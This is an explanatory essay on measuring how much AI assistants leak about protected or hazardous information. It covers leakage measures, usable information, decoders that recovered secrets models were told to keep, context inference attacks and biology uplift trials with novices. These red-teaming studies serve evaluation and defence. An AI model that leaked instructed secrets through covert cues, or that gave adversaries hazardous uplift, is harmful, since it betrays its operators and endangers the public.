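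Suppose a council publishes the number of red front doors in a street of 200 houses, with a random error of a few doors either way. If the residents chose their colours independently, the error hides the colour of Bob's door. But if one landlord painted all 200 doors the same colour, anyone who knows this and sees a published figure of 197 can work out that Bob's door is red. The council's protection therefore depends on the assumption that residents choose their colours independently.

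Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, argue that useful guarantees are still possible if the provider decides which kinds of fact to protect. They would let a release disclose facts that anyone who knows the true distribution of the data could predict, such as the average of a very large sample. They would protect facts that remain hard to guess even for that person, such as a single row of the database. On this view, a provider may publish the average height of Lithuanian women even if an adversary has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than that average. The adversary can then work out her height, but this doesn't count as a breach, because someone who already knew the distribution of heights could have done so from the remark alone.

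They also prove that if leakage under the true distribution is limited tightly enough, the release can't disclose a protected fact to any adversary, whatever their prior, provided the adversary hasn't ruled out anything that is actually possible. "Disclosing" here means making the adversary certain, or arbitrarily close to certain, so leaving an adversary 95 per cent sure doesn't count.

This works well for databases but poorly for hazardous questions. Saeidian and colleagues would protect the bakery's combination, because even an expert on safes can't guess it, but they would release the shop's rule for setting safes, because any locksmith who works there knows it. Many of the answers that AI providers want to withhold are, like the rule, general facts that specialists could predict.

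### Limits that hold for every prior

Some measures give a limit without asking what the adversary believes. The best known is capacity, the highest min-entropy leakage that a system can have under any prior. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) credits Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi with a simple formula for it:

capacity = log₂ Σ (largest P(y | x) over all x), summed over every possible reply y

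The worst-case capacity is the base-2 logarithm of a sum, which adds up the highest probability of each reply under any possible truth. If an assistant is right about a coin 80 per cent of the time, whichever side is up, that probability is 0.8 for both "heads" and "tails". The sum is 1.6, so the capacity is 0.68 bits. On average, the assistant can multiply an adversary's chance of naming the right side by at most 1.6. An adversary who starts at 50 per cent reaches that limit, rising to 80 per cent. One who is already 90 per cent sure of heads will say "heads" whatever the assistant replies, so their chance of being right doesn't improve.

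Capacity also limits leakage for every gain function without negative values. Alvim and colleagues proved this in their 2012 paper on gain functions, and the result has become known as the "miracle" theorem. The proof is short:

V_g after = Σ over y of [max over w of Σ p(x) P(y | x) g(w, x)]

≤ Σ over y of [largest P(y | x)] × [max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)]

= 2^capacity × V_g before

The second line replaces each P(y | x) with the largest one for that reply. If no gain is negative, this cannot lower the total. The theorem therefore does not cover the cautious adversary, who loses 9 for a wrong answer. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) adds that some prior and gain function together always reach the limit, so tightening it requires an assumption about the adversary.

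The theorem also assumes that adversaries average their gains in the ordinary way. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that leakage can then exceed capacity. Suppose a risk-averse gambler values a bet by averaging the square roots of the payoffs and squaring the result. A one-in-four chance of guessing a secret and winning €1 is worth about 6 cents to them. If the system reveals the secret, the bet is worth €1, which is a 16-fold gain even though the system's capacity allows only a fourfold one.

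An adversary may want something related to the secret instead of the secret itself, and the designer may not know what. To cover this case, *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the system's output can raise the chance of correctly guessing anything that depends on the secret. Maximal leakage can be calculated with the capacity formula, except that the largest P(y | x) for each reply is taken only over truths with nonzero probability. The result does not depend on how likely each of those truths is.

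The adversary who was 90 per cent sure of heads gained nothing when guessing the coin, but can gain when guessing something that depends on it. Suppose one of nine guests, chosen at random, wins a prize if the coin lands heads, and a tenth guest wins if it lands tails. Each guest then has a 10 per cent chance of winning. An adversary trying to name the winner has a 10 per cent chance of being right before the assistant speaks and a 16 per cent chance on average afterwards, again a factor of 1.6. The proof likewise splits every likely truth into pieces that are all equally hard to guess.

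Issa and colleagues show that the limit still holds when the adversary makes several guesses, accepts a near miss or chooses what to guess after seeing the output. If the maximal leakage is 3 bits, no adversary's chance of guessing anything rises more than eightfold on average. They note that the designer cannot control the adversary's initial chance of guessing correctly.

### Why the limits are nearly useless for free text

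These limits work well for a system with few possible replies. If an assistant can only answer "yes" or "no", each reply has a capacity of at most 1 bit. After ten such replies, a caller facing a million equally likely combinations has at most a 1,024 in a million chance of opening the safe, whatever they asked.

A chatbot's replies are much less restricted. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits of information, and a reply of exactly 100 tokens can carry up to 1,700 bits. Such a reply can't raise anyone's chance of success by more than a factor of 2¹⁷⁰⁰, but no probability could plausibly rise that much anyway.

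A second limit is that maximal leakage can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible secrets, as Issa and colleagues prove. For a question with four options, that is 2 bits. But a system that answers the question outright also leaks 2 bits, so the provider learns from this limit only that the adversary's chance of answering correctly might rise from 1/4 to 1.

The true capacity could be far below both limits, but nobody can calculate it, because the formula needs the probability of every reply under every possible truth. An analyst can rerun an ordinary program with a different secret, but can't change a fact about the world, such as which planet has the shortest day, and rerun a language model. An evaluator could put a made-up secret in the model's instructions and vary it, but this would test how well the model protects information in its instructions, and most hazardous knowledge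 comes from its training data.

Estimating the figure from samples doesn't help either. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible replies, and without limit as the probability of the least likely truth approaches zero. An evaluator therefore has to assume a minimum for that probability before starting, and even then 2¹⁷⁰⁰ possible replies would require far too many samples.

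### Priors close to zero

Instead of using capacity, a provider might take the largest IIL over all possible priors. Suppose a coin has landed heads and "heads" is the forbidden answer. If the adversary believes the assistant is never wrong, hearing "heads" makes them certain, whatever their prior above zero, and the IIL is log₂ (1 ÷ prior). The table compares the IIL in bits for this adversary and for one who thinks the assistant is right about coins 99 times in 100.

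| Prior for heads | Assistant thought infallible | Assistant thought 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 2.93 |
| 0.03 | 5.06 | 3.51 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.82 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.59 |
| 0.000001 | 19.93 | 0.0007 |

The middle column has no maximum, since every halving of the prior adds another bit. If a provider puts all priors into Φ, the largest IIL is therefore infinite for any system that convincingly answers the question, whether it does so rarely or every time, so the provider can't use this figure to rank such systems.

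The right-hand column has a maximum of about 3.5 bits, because someone who starts out nearly sure of tails will attribute a surprising reply to error. In the general version by Saeidian and colleagues, the largest leakage from a single reply, over all priors, is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the reply's probabilities under two different truths. For the 99 per cent assistant, that is log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits. If a reply is impossible under even one truth, the ratio is infinite.

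The provider doesn't choose how much an adversary trusts the system, so it can't rely on the right-hand column, even though that column may look more realistic because AI systems make mistakes. Leakage has no maximum over a collection of adversaries that covers every prior and every degree of trust, so the provider has to leave some adversaries out.

Expected IIL under coherent updating cannot be infinite, since it never exceeds 0.53 bits for a single forbidden answer. As calculated earlier, however, a system that tells everyone the answer also stays below this limit.

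### Deciding whom to leave out

*Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) describes the same dilemma for rules about publishing data. If regulators accept no assumptions about who will read a release, they can permit only releases that contain no information. If they accept whatever assumption is offered, they can permit any release, since even the raw data are harmless if nobody looks at them. The paper argues that assumptions should not be tailored to get a particular result, and it rejects the assumption that all potential adversaries have almost no background knowledge. By that standard, an AI provider couldn't include only complete beginners in Φ.

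The simplest restriction is a floor on probabilities. The provider considers only adversaries who give every option at least, say, a tenth of an equal share of the probability, as Clarkson and colleagues did with their admissible beliefs. The floor makes every score finite, and it mostly excludes people who are confidently wrong, whose scores reflect their mistakes more than the system. It also keeps Saeidian and colleagues' measure finite, since that measure can't exceed the logarithm of 1 ÷ (the smallest prior).

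However, the floor often determines the answer. For any system that convincingly reveals the truth, the largest IIL is exactly log₂ (1 ÷ floor), so every such system gets the same figure, and a provider could lower it by raising the floor. The floor also doesn't resolve Dwork's objection. Suppose a caller is 90 per cent sure of the friend's hint about the delivery date and otherwise considers all million combinations equally likely. This caller meets the floor, because they give every combination at least a tenth of an equal share of the probability, yet learning the delivery date alone gives them about 7.7 bits.

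A provider can instead write down a few profiles, such as a passer-by, a customer who knows the shop's rule and a former employee who knows the rule and the model of safe. Other people can then object to the list, and evaluators can recruit people who fit each profile and measure their priors. However, a short list misses some adversaries. *Flaws of syntactic privacy definitions*, a page about older methods of anonymizing data, calls choosing the attacker to guard against "a difficult policy decision" and warns that a wrong choice can be disastrous. A provider also has a reason to prefer profiles that produce low figures. Having somebody else write the list would help, but they would still be guessing who the adversaries are.

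The third option is to plan for an adversary who lacks only one fact, such as someone who knows two of the three numbers in a lock's combination. Privacy researchers use a similar figure, the informed adversary, who knows every entry in a database except one. With this option, evaluators don't have to settle how much people know, and when a reply reveals a single fact, the measured leakage is often the highest for any plausible adversary.

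However, almost every fact is the last one that somebody needs. The number of bolts in the safe door is worth 3 bits to a caller who already has the rule and the date. If the provider plans for a person who lacks only that fact, and does so for every fact, Dwork's result applies again and the provider can't answer anything useful. The person who lacks one fact also isn't always the worst case. When the assistant reveals the whole combination, the passer-by gains 19.9 bits and the caller who lacked only the date gains 8.5. In the street with 200 matching doors, a neighbour who has seen every door but Bob's learns nothing from the council's published figure, because they already know what colour his must be, but somebody who has never visited the street learns the colour from that figure.

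The most defensible list of profiles probably includes people who are missing a single fact only where there is evidence that they exist, as with former staff who know the rule. The floor then only has to keep misinformed people from dominating the result. The provider should also name the profile that produced the largest leakage, because 8.5 bits calls for a different response if that profile fits three former employees than if it fits every customer.

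## How the adversary's reasoning ability changes what counts as leakage

Suppose the bakery buys a new safe with two dials, paints 2,021 on the safe's door and tells everyone that the combination is the two different primes below 100 whose product is that number, smaller first. A perfect reasoner who reads the door needs no other fact to know that the combination is 43-47. But the 25 primes below 100 form 300 pairs, and a customer who hasn't tried the arithmetic considers them all equally likely. If an assistant tells her that 43 times 47 is 2,021, she gains 8.2 bits of information about the combination and the perfect reasoner gains none.

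The same problem arises for an AI system that only states things already in a library. An ideal reasoner who had read the whole library would learn nothing from the system's answers, so measured against that reasoner, the system never leaks. The ideal reasoner is therefore a poor model of real people, who do learn from such answers.

Shannon's measures of information assume that the reader has unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where this assumption leads to strange results. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information. The program AlphaZero had only the rules of its games and a simple training procedure, yet it came to play better than any human. By the classical measures, it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues conclude that how much information an object holds depends on the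 observer's computing resources.

### Information that a particular kind of reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) keeps Shannon's approach but limits the reader to a class of predictors, V. A predictor turns a text into probabilities for the possible answers, and V contains the predictors that a certain kind of reader could use. It might contain every predictor a person could apply in ten minutes without a calculator, or every predictor a language model of a given size can compute.

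As in Bob and Alice's game, a predictor that gives the right answer a probability p pays a penalty of log (1/p), known as its log loss. Usable information is the difference between two best achievable averages:

H_V(Y) = lowest average log loss in V without the text

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average log loss in V with the text

Usable information from X about Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

For example, a card lists the results of two coin flips, and the question is whether they match. Without the card, the best prediction is 50 per cent, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Readers in a hurry look only at the first result, so their best prediction is still 50 per cent and the card gives them no usable information. Readers who look at both results know the answer and gain the full bit.

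If the class V contains every possible predictor, the best one gives the true probabilities, and Xu and colleagues prove that usable information then equals mutual information. For smaller classes, they require that a reader be free to disregard the text, a condition they call optional ignorance. This guarantees that usable information is never negative.

The data processing inequality, which states that processing a text cannot raise its mutual information with anything else, does not hold for the information a reader can extract. If somebody replaces the two results on the card with the word "match" or "different", the hurried readers get 1 bit instead of 0.

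Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. As in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the encrypted text still determines the original, so both have the same mutual information with the answer to any question about the message. But the encrypted text has almost no usable information for someone who can only read ordinary language. Decrypting it creates usable information, although it adds nothing that wasn't there in principle. RSA's security also depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers. Anyone can multiply 43 by 47 to get 2,021, and a customer who divides 2,021 by each prime in turn will reach 43 on the fourteenth attempt. If the primes had hundreds of digits, no actual person would know the combination, though the perfect reasoner still would.

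### Helping without adding facts

Much of what a good assistant does resembles decryption, in that it gives no new facts to a perfect reasoner who has the same material. The assistant can explain that 2,021 is 45² − 2², which factors, like any difference of two squares, into (45 − 2) × (45 + 2). It can correct a customer who ruled out 43 as a factor because she made a mistake in the division. It can also find the one paragraph in a long manual for a safe that matters to someone with ten minutes to read.

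Selection is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a town archive has 1,000 public pages, and one of them gives the combination of a safe with a million possible settings. A reader with time for 20 pages, chosen at random, has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. The combination holds 19.9 bits of information, so the archive gives this reader about 0.4 bits on average. If an assistant tells the reader which page to open, the reader gets all 19.9 bits.

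How much of that should the evaluator credit to the assistant? The page number alone is worthless, so subtracting the value of the archive from the value of the page number gives −0.4 bits, which is clearly wrong. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, faced this problem when they studied what the internal layers of language models encode about words. Their solution gives the reader the background material in both halves of the comparison:

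H_V(Y | background) − H_V(Y | background and reply)

For the archive, this is 19.5 bits. For an unlimited reader, who gets the combination from the archive alone, it is zero. The choice of formula made a smaller difference in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments. In one layer of ELMo, an older language model, the usable information about a word's part of speech was 0.16 bits by simple subtraction and 0.20 bits by their method. Their definition is still the closest in this literature to what a leakage evaluator wants, because the background can stand for whatever the adversary already has.

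A change to a text can also matter to one kind of reader but not another. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied over six million Etsy product listings and measured how much information a language model could extract from them about whether an AI shopping agent would pick the product. Listings from after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more of this information, over 40 per cent of the largest possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change. The data are observational, so they don't establish why the listings changed.

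### The best reader in a class and an actual reader

Usable information measures how much the best predictor in a class can gain, but a real adversary may predict much worse. Suppose a prize is placed in one of four boxes, chosen at random each day, and a superstitious player thinks yesterday's box is twice as likely as any other. By the player's own estimate, learning yesterday's box provides about 0.08 bits of information. In fact, it makes the player's predictions worse by about 0.07 bits. The usable information is zero, because the best predictor in the player's class would ignore yesterday's box. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) uses an example of this form to argue for measuring what a particular learner gains or loses from information, given its beliefs and the limited data it has seen.

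The definition of usable information also works only when the answers vary. For a single fixed question, such as which planet has the shortest day, almost any class of predictors includes one that always answers "Jupiter". That predictor has no loss with or without the text, so the usable information is zero even for a class of complete beginners. An evaluator has to average over many questions or use the probabilities of an actual reader. IIL uses an actual reader's probabilities, so a system that repeats only public facts can still have a high score.

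When readers are badly calibrated, the usable information measured for them can exceed the information the text contains. Suppose every reader in a class always gives 99 per cent to one side of a fair coin, even before the flip is announced. Their average loss is then 3.3 bits, because half the time they are almost certain of the wrong side. After a truthful announcement they give 99 per cent to the correct side, and the loss falls to 0.01 bits. The usable information is therefore about 3.3 bits, although the flip carries only one. The leak measured for Clarkson and colleagues' misinformed attacker was too large for the same reason. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that a reader's gain can't exceed the mutual information if the reader's unaided beliefs are at least as close to the truth as the average of the beliefs they would hold after seeing each possible text. The coin readers don't meet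 this condition because they start at 99 to 1, while the average of their later beliefs is 50 to 50.

### Different decoders, different leaks

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* measures how much leakage depends on the reader. The researchers put a random number in the instructions of eight commercial models, told them to keep it secret, and then made ordinary requests, such as asking for a list of random numbers. All eight refused to state the number when asked directly. But a model told to protect 47 tends to avoid writing it, so a list without any 47s contains a clue that most people would miss.

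The researchers read such clues with decoders, which are programs that turn a model's replies into probabilities for each digit of the secret. A decoder with no information gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10, which leaves log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, of uncertainty per digit. The simplest decoder, majority vote, ignores the replies and always names the most common digit, so it is right about 10 per cent of the time. A second decoder counts how often each digit appears and applies Bayes' theorem. The other four are small language models that the researchers trained on replies whose secrets they knew.

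With the best combination of decoder and request, the researchers recovered every two-digit number in the test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82 per cent of four-digit numbers from Opus and 44 per cent from Gemini, where a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. For eight-digit numbers, the best result was 41 per cent of individual digits, from Gemini. Picking the best of many combinations favours lucky results, but luck can't explain results this far above blind guessing.

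Here too, a decoder can be accurate and still uncertain. Uncertainty about the two digits starts at 6.64 bits, and the best decoders reduced it to 0.54 bits for Gemini and 2.06 for Opus. So even the decoder that named every Opus number correctly typically gave each correct digit a probability of only about a half.

A more elaborate decoder isn't always better. One of the four trained decoders works out the digits in order, using each guess to choose its next request. On four-digit secrets, it raised the recovery rate for Opus from 44 to 82 per cent, but its rate on Gemini was only 23 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for fixed requests.

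In a separate experiment, the researchers hid a single digit, gave six of the models 178 requests from real users and applied four simpler decoders to the replies. One decoder counted digits, and the others used the length of the reply, 22 features of its style, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a sentence means. The table gives the percentage of 80 test cases in which each decoder found the digit. Random guessing would find it in 10 per cent.

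| Model | Digit counts | Length | Style | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.8 | 68.8 | 33.8 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 57.5 | 38.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.3 | 53.8 | 33.8 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3 | 52.5 | 36.3 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 11.3 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

An evaluator who only counted digits would conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro leaks badly and that Opus leaks little or nothing, since Opus's 16.3 per cent is not significantly above chance in a test of this size. Using only embeddings would lead to the opposite conclusion. The embedding decoder still found the secret digit in 61.3 per cent of the Opus cases after the researchers deleted every digit from the replies, so it did not need the digit to be written there. When they retrained the decoders on shuffled secrets, none did significantly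 better than chance.

A small model with the right training can also infer more from a text than a larger model without it. In one test, Opus received a set of remembered facts about a user and wrote texts such as work emails. Other models then tried to tell from each text which facts Opus had been given. DeepSeek-R1, a large model that was only prompted to look for the facts, had a true-positive rate just 0.058 above its false-positive rate. The gap was 0.319 for a much smaller model trained on the task. The test covered only one user's profile.

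A decoder's failure is only weak evidence that the replies leak nothing. The researchers report that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast never leaked above chance for secrets of four or more digits, and that more training data didn't help their decoder with two-digit secrets. That is decent evidence about the limits of the decoders they tried. In another test on GPT-5.4 nano, the decoder had over 10 bits of uncertainty, worse than the 6.64 bits of a uniform guess. The decoder was confidently wrong, and an adversary who ignored it would still have had 6.64 bits of uncertainty, so the result doesn't mean the replies contained negative information.

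Leakage depends on what the adversary can observe as well as on their skill. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports success rates of up to 80 per cent at inferring hidden context from the outputs of models that handle images and text, and up to 100 per cent when the adversary has some additional access.

The researchers chose the secrets in these experiments at random, so every reader starts from the same prior, and the researchers could produce thousands of replies with known answers to train on. Hazardous knowledge has neither advantage, because adversaries start with very different amounts of it and its facts are fixed rather than drawn at random. The experiments are therefore good evidence that measured leakage depends on the decoder, but they can't be used to estimate how much a model's answers would teach someone about a hazardous subject.

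### Estimating mutual information with a neural network

When there are too many possible replies to list, researchers often estimate mutual information with a variational lower bound. They train a neural network called a critic to tell real reply-secret pairs from shuffled ones. If the critic can tell them apart, the reply must carry information about the secret, and a formula turns the critic's scores into a number of bits that the true mutual information should exceed. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) use three such bounds (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE) to estimate how much a model's output reveals about whether an attack has succeeded. They take the largest of the three and call the result conservative.

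A lower bound on leakage is conservative for someone who wants to prove that a leak exists. A provider who wants to show that leakage is small needs an upper bound, because a low estimate may only mean that the critic failed to detect the information. The largest of three noisy estimates also tends to be too high, so it may not even be a reliable lower bound.

Sample size sets a more basic limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every distribution can't exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit in terms of sample size, which must grow exponentially with the mutual information. A thousand samples can therefore certify at most about 10 bits, and certifying a leak of the archive's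 whole 19.9-bit combination would take about a million.

Evaluators who plant random digits avoid this limit because they already know the secret's entropy and only have to subtract the decoder's estimated loss from it. This is how one can conclude that Gemini's replies held at least 6.1 of the 6.64 bits. Usable information is also easier to estimate, though the result applies only to V. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is simple enough and no predictor's log loss is extreme, the estimate comes close to the true value with a moderate number of samples.

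### Why a weak reader's result sets no limit for a strong one

A leakage result for one class of reader is a poor guide to leakage for a stronger class. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the class never raises the best achievable loss, with or without the text. But usable information is the difference between those two losses, which can rise or fall.

The bakery door example shows that reasoning ability can change leakage in both directions. Three people all know the rule and the number on the door. The first has a list of primes but never calculates, the second will follow a calculation once it is set out, and the third has already worked through the divisions. The table gives the IIL in bits for three replies.

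| Reply | Never calculates | Follows a calculation | Has solved it already |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2,021 is 45² − 2²" | 0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| "The first dial is 43" | 0.4 | 8.2 | 0 |
| "The combination is 43-47" | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 |

An evaluator who tested the first reply only on the weakest reader would report no leak and miss the 8.2 bits that the second reader gains. Testing the third reply only on the weakest reader would give 8.2 bits, far more than the strongest reader gains. Testing only the strongest reader would give zero for all three replies, which is the ideal-reasoner paradox again.

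Protection against one adversary may also fail against another of similar strength. Xu and colleagues tested methods that transform personal data to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a neural network. The transformation is trained against an opposing network that tries to recover the attribute. On three standard datasets, the methods worked well against the kind of network used in training but failed against other kinds. Similarly, if a provider tunes a system until one test adversary learns nothing, the system may still leak information to a different adversary.

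A difference in measured leakage between two adversaries is hard to interpret. Glukhov and colleagues, for example, measured a higher average impermissible information leakage (IIL) on biology questions with one adversary model than with the other. The first model may have drawn better conclusions from the replies, asked better questions or known less at the start. Average priors and posteriors for each adversary would at least separate the last explanation from the other two.

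## Web search, textbooks and open models as the comparison

An adversary's prior depends on what they can look up as well as what they remember. To measure how much a reply leaked, an evaluator therefore has to set a comparison condition, which specifies the other sources the adversary could have used and for how long.

Suppose the assistant tells a caller outright that the bakery's original safe, which has a million combinations, opens with 14-03-04. The safe maker's website gives the number of bolts, and the town library has a trade handbook containing the shop's rule. An older chatbot can tell the caller that the bakery's safe arrived in March, and a newer model that anyone can download for free can give the exact date. Each row of the table adds one source to those above it and assumes that the caller finds everything relevant in it.

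| Sources without the assistant | Chance of naming the combination | IIL of the reply in bits | Rise in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | almost 1 |
| Plus web search | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | almost 1 |
| Plus the library | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | 0.997 |
| Plus the older chatbot | 1 in 31 | 5.0 | 0.968 |
| Plus the downloadable model | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reply is the same in every row, but its leakage ranges from 19.9 bits to zero. The website makes no difference by itself, because the number of bolts is useless to someone who doesn't know the rule. The last column shows the additive leakage for an adversary with one guess. It hardly changes until the adversary has the downloadable model, so an evaluator who reported only success rates might think the choice among the first four conditions didn't matter.

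People don't find everything a source contains. The reader with time for 20 of the town archive's 1,000 pages had only a 2 per cent chance of reaching the page that mattered. Most human trials account for this by giving the sources to a control group and measuring what its members achieve. The group's score depends on who its members are and how much time they have, so an evaluator has to report both along with the list of sources.

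### Marginal risk

Policy researchers use the term marginal risk for the danger that a new system adds to what would exist without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to general-purpose AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier policy brief had recommended measuring the risk of such models against closed models or against technologies that existed before. Kapoor and colleagues turned this into six steps:

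1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that additional risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A leakage measurement mostly helps with the second and fourth steps. Suppose the trade handbook goes online, revealing the shop's rule to everybody. The rule leaks a lot about the combinations of newly delivered safes, but if every owner changes the combination on the first day, nobody can use the rule to open them. An evaluator who looked only at the leakage figure would overstate the danger.

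Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk of open models, and that researchers who disagreed about misuse had often analysed different steps under different assumptions. The framework can expose such disagreements but doesn't settle them. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) accepts the principle and recommends comparing the use of AI models for search with existing web search, but notes that the framework defines steps without exact assessment criteria. Two evaluators could follow all six steps and reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant if one compared it with a library and the other with a downloadable model.

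### Novices with and without language models

Early trials with web search as the comparison found that AI models gave attackers little extra help. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest published a RAND Corporation red-team study, in which people play the part of attackers. AI CERTS's *OpenAI Evaluations Strengthen AI Biological Safety Governance*, a second-hand account from a certification company, summarizes RAND's work as suggesting "minimal operational uplift" over the open internet. OpenAI's early result with GPT-4 was similar, but neither finding is a guide to current systems.

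Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Scale AI or SecureBio, compared web search with the models of 2025 in two experiments with 57 people in all. Ten participants, classed as non-STEM, had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they did written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without language models, so each person served as their own control. The other 47 had a STEM background and could program in Python. Each usually did one long task, either with the models or without.

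The tasks came from eight tests of biological knowledge and skill. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice task to 13 hours for the longest exercise. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

People in the control condition could use ordinary web search and other sources, but no language model. Google puts AI-written summaries above some results, so these participants had to search in the "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out. In the other condition, participants could also use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several more models, including one that searches the web and writes a research report.

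The control group therefore had the 2025 web without language models. This comparison can show what language models as a whole have added, but not what one more model would add for somebody who already uses the others.

Because participants could consult several models, the result also can't be divided among the companies that made them. Suppose five assistants all know the answer to a quiz question. If any one of them is removed, the player can still get the answer from the others. Each provider can therefore truthfully report that its assistant added nothing beyond what the other four would have revealed, even though the player would have had to guess if all five were removed.

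In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as the control group. Zhang and colleagues describe them in the abstract as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For a control group with 5 per cent accuracy, the odds ratio's confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12 and 27 per cent with the models.

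The same odds ratio would mean a different relative gain in accuracy with a better-equipped control group. If people with web search had been right half the time, an odds ratio of 4.16 would correspond to 81 per cent accuracy in the treatment group, only 1.6 times as high. Readers who compare odds ratios from trials with different comparison conditions can easily misjudge which system helped more.

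A longer time limit would probably not have helped the control group. Its scores changed little from one half-hour record to the next, while the scores of people with the models rose on most tests. The largest gap was on one coding task, where people with the models averaged 0.778 and people without them averaged 0.167.

Although the novices with models outscored experts on some tests, they often scored lower than the models alone. They scored 0.253 on the molecular biology test, against 0.492 for a model alone, and 0.422 on LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, against 0.605. They clearly beat the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where they scored 0.278 against its 0.211. These figures describe what novices got out of the models in 2025, and a more skilful user could have got more out of the same models.

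Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, because a chatbot has no convincing placebo. Control participants could have used a model elsewhere, although most of those on the written tasks worked in person for hourly pay and had little reason to cheat.

A third weakness affects the comparison condition. Some participants discovered that questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench were online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the direct answers for LAB-Bench. These measures make sense if the test questions stand in for hazardous ones whose answers aren't on any web page. But a real adversary would read such a page, and an assistant that repeats an answer the adversary would have found anyway leaks nothing to them.

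### When everyone starts with the key paper

The gap between the groups disappeared on the 13-hour design exercise, for which everyone received the published paper. Participants studied the paper for up to two hours before starting six timed parts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the paper, which participants had to interpret but didn't have to find. Providing it moved the control group several rows down the table in the safe example before the exercise began. The models didn't receive the paper, so they had to find suitable literature themselves.

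The explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't test it. Only 15 people took part, seven or eight in each group, so a substantial difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected. The results also varied across the parts of the exercise, which doesn't look like a uniform absence of help. The groups tied on the first part, people with the models did better on the fourth, and people without them did better on the second, third and fifth.

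The admitted flaws affect some comparisons more than others. The instructions for human participants mistakenly left out a required section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the last part, so the researchers marked people on the other seven. The omission affected both groups of people, so it can't explain why the gap between them closed. It mainly undermines the comparison with models working alone, which the researchers marked on all ten criteria. Two of the four models that worked alone also refused most or all of the requests and received zeros, which lowered the models' average. Refusals could also have reduced the novices' gain, since a model that refuses to answer gives no help.

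A trial could test the explanation with four groups, given the paper, the models, both or neither. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the models should help people without the paper much more than people with it. The trial would also show how much of a model's leakage comes from finding sources, which a good librarian could match, and how much from explaining them.

### Freely downloadable models

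Web search is no longer the only thing an adversary could use instead of a guarded assistant. They could also download a model without safeguards. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, build this into their definition of uplift. They compare a strong model, which refuses harmful requests, with a weak one that answers anything but knows less:

uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate of the weak model

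Both rates are measured on the same questions. Their difference is the additive leakage to an adversary who gets one guess and starts from the weak model's success rate.

Many existing safety tests can't show uplift by this definition. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and unrestricted open models are enough to solve most of the tasks, so the baseline score is already close to the maximum. They therefore looked for questions that weak models answer no better than chance, strong models with safeguards refuse to answer, and strong models without safeguards can answer. The last condition excludes impossible questions, on which nobody could show uplift either.

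To find such questions, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite items from an older multiple-choice test, WMDP, and passed 4,800 candidates through three filters.

| Filter | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Three strong, willing models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
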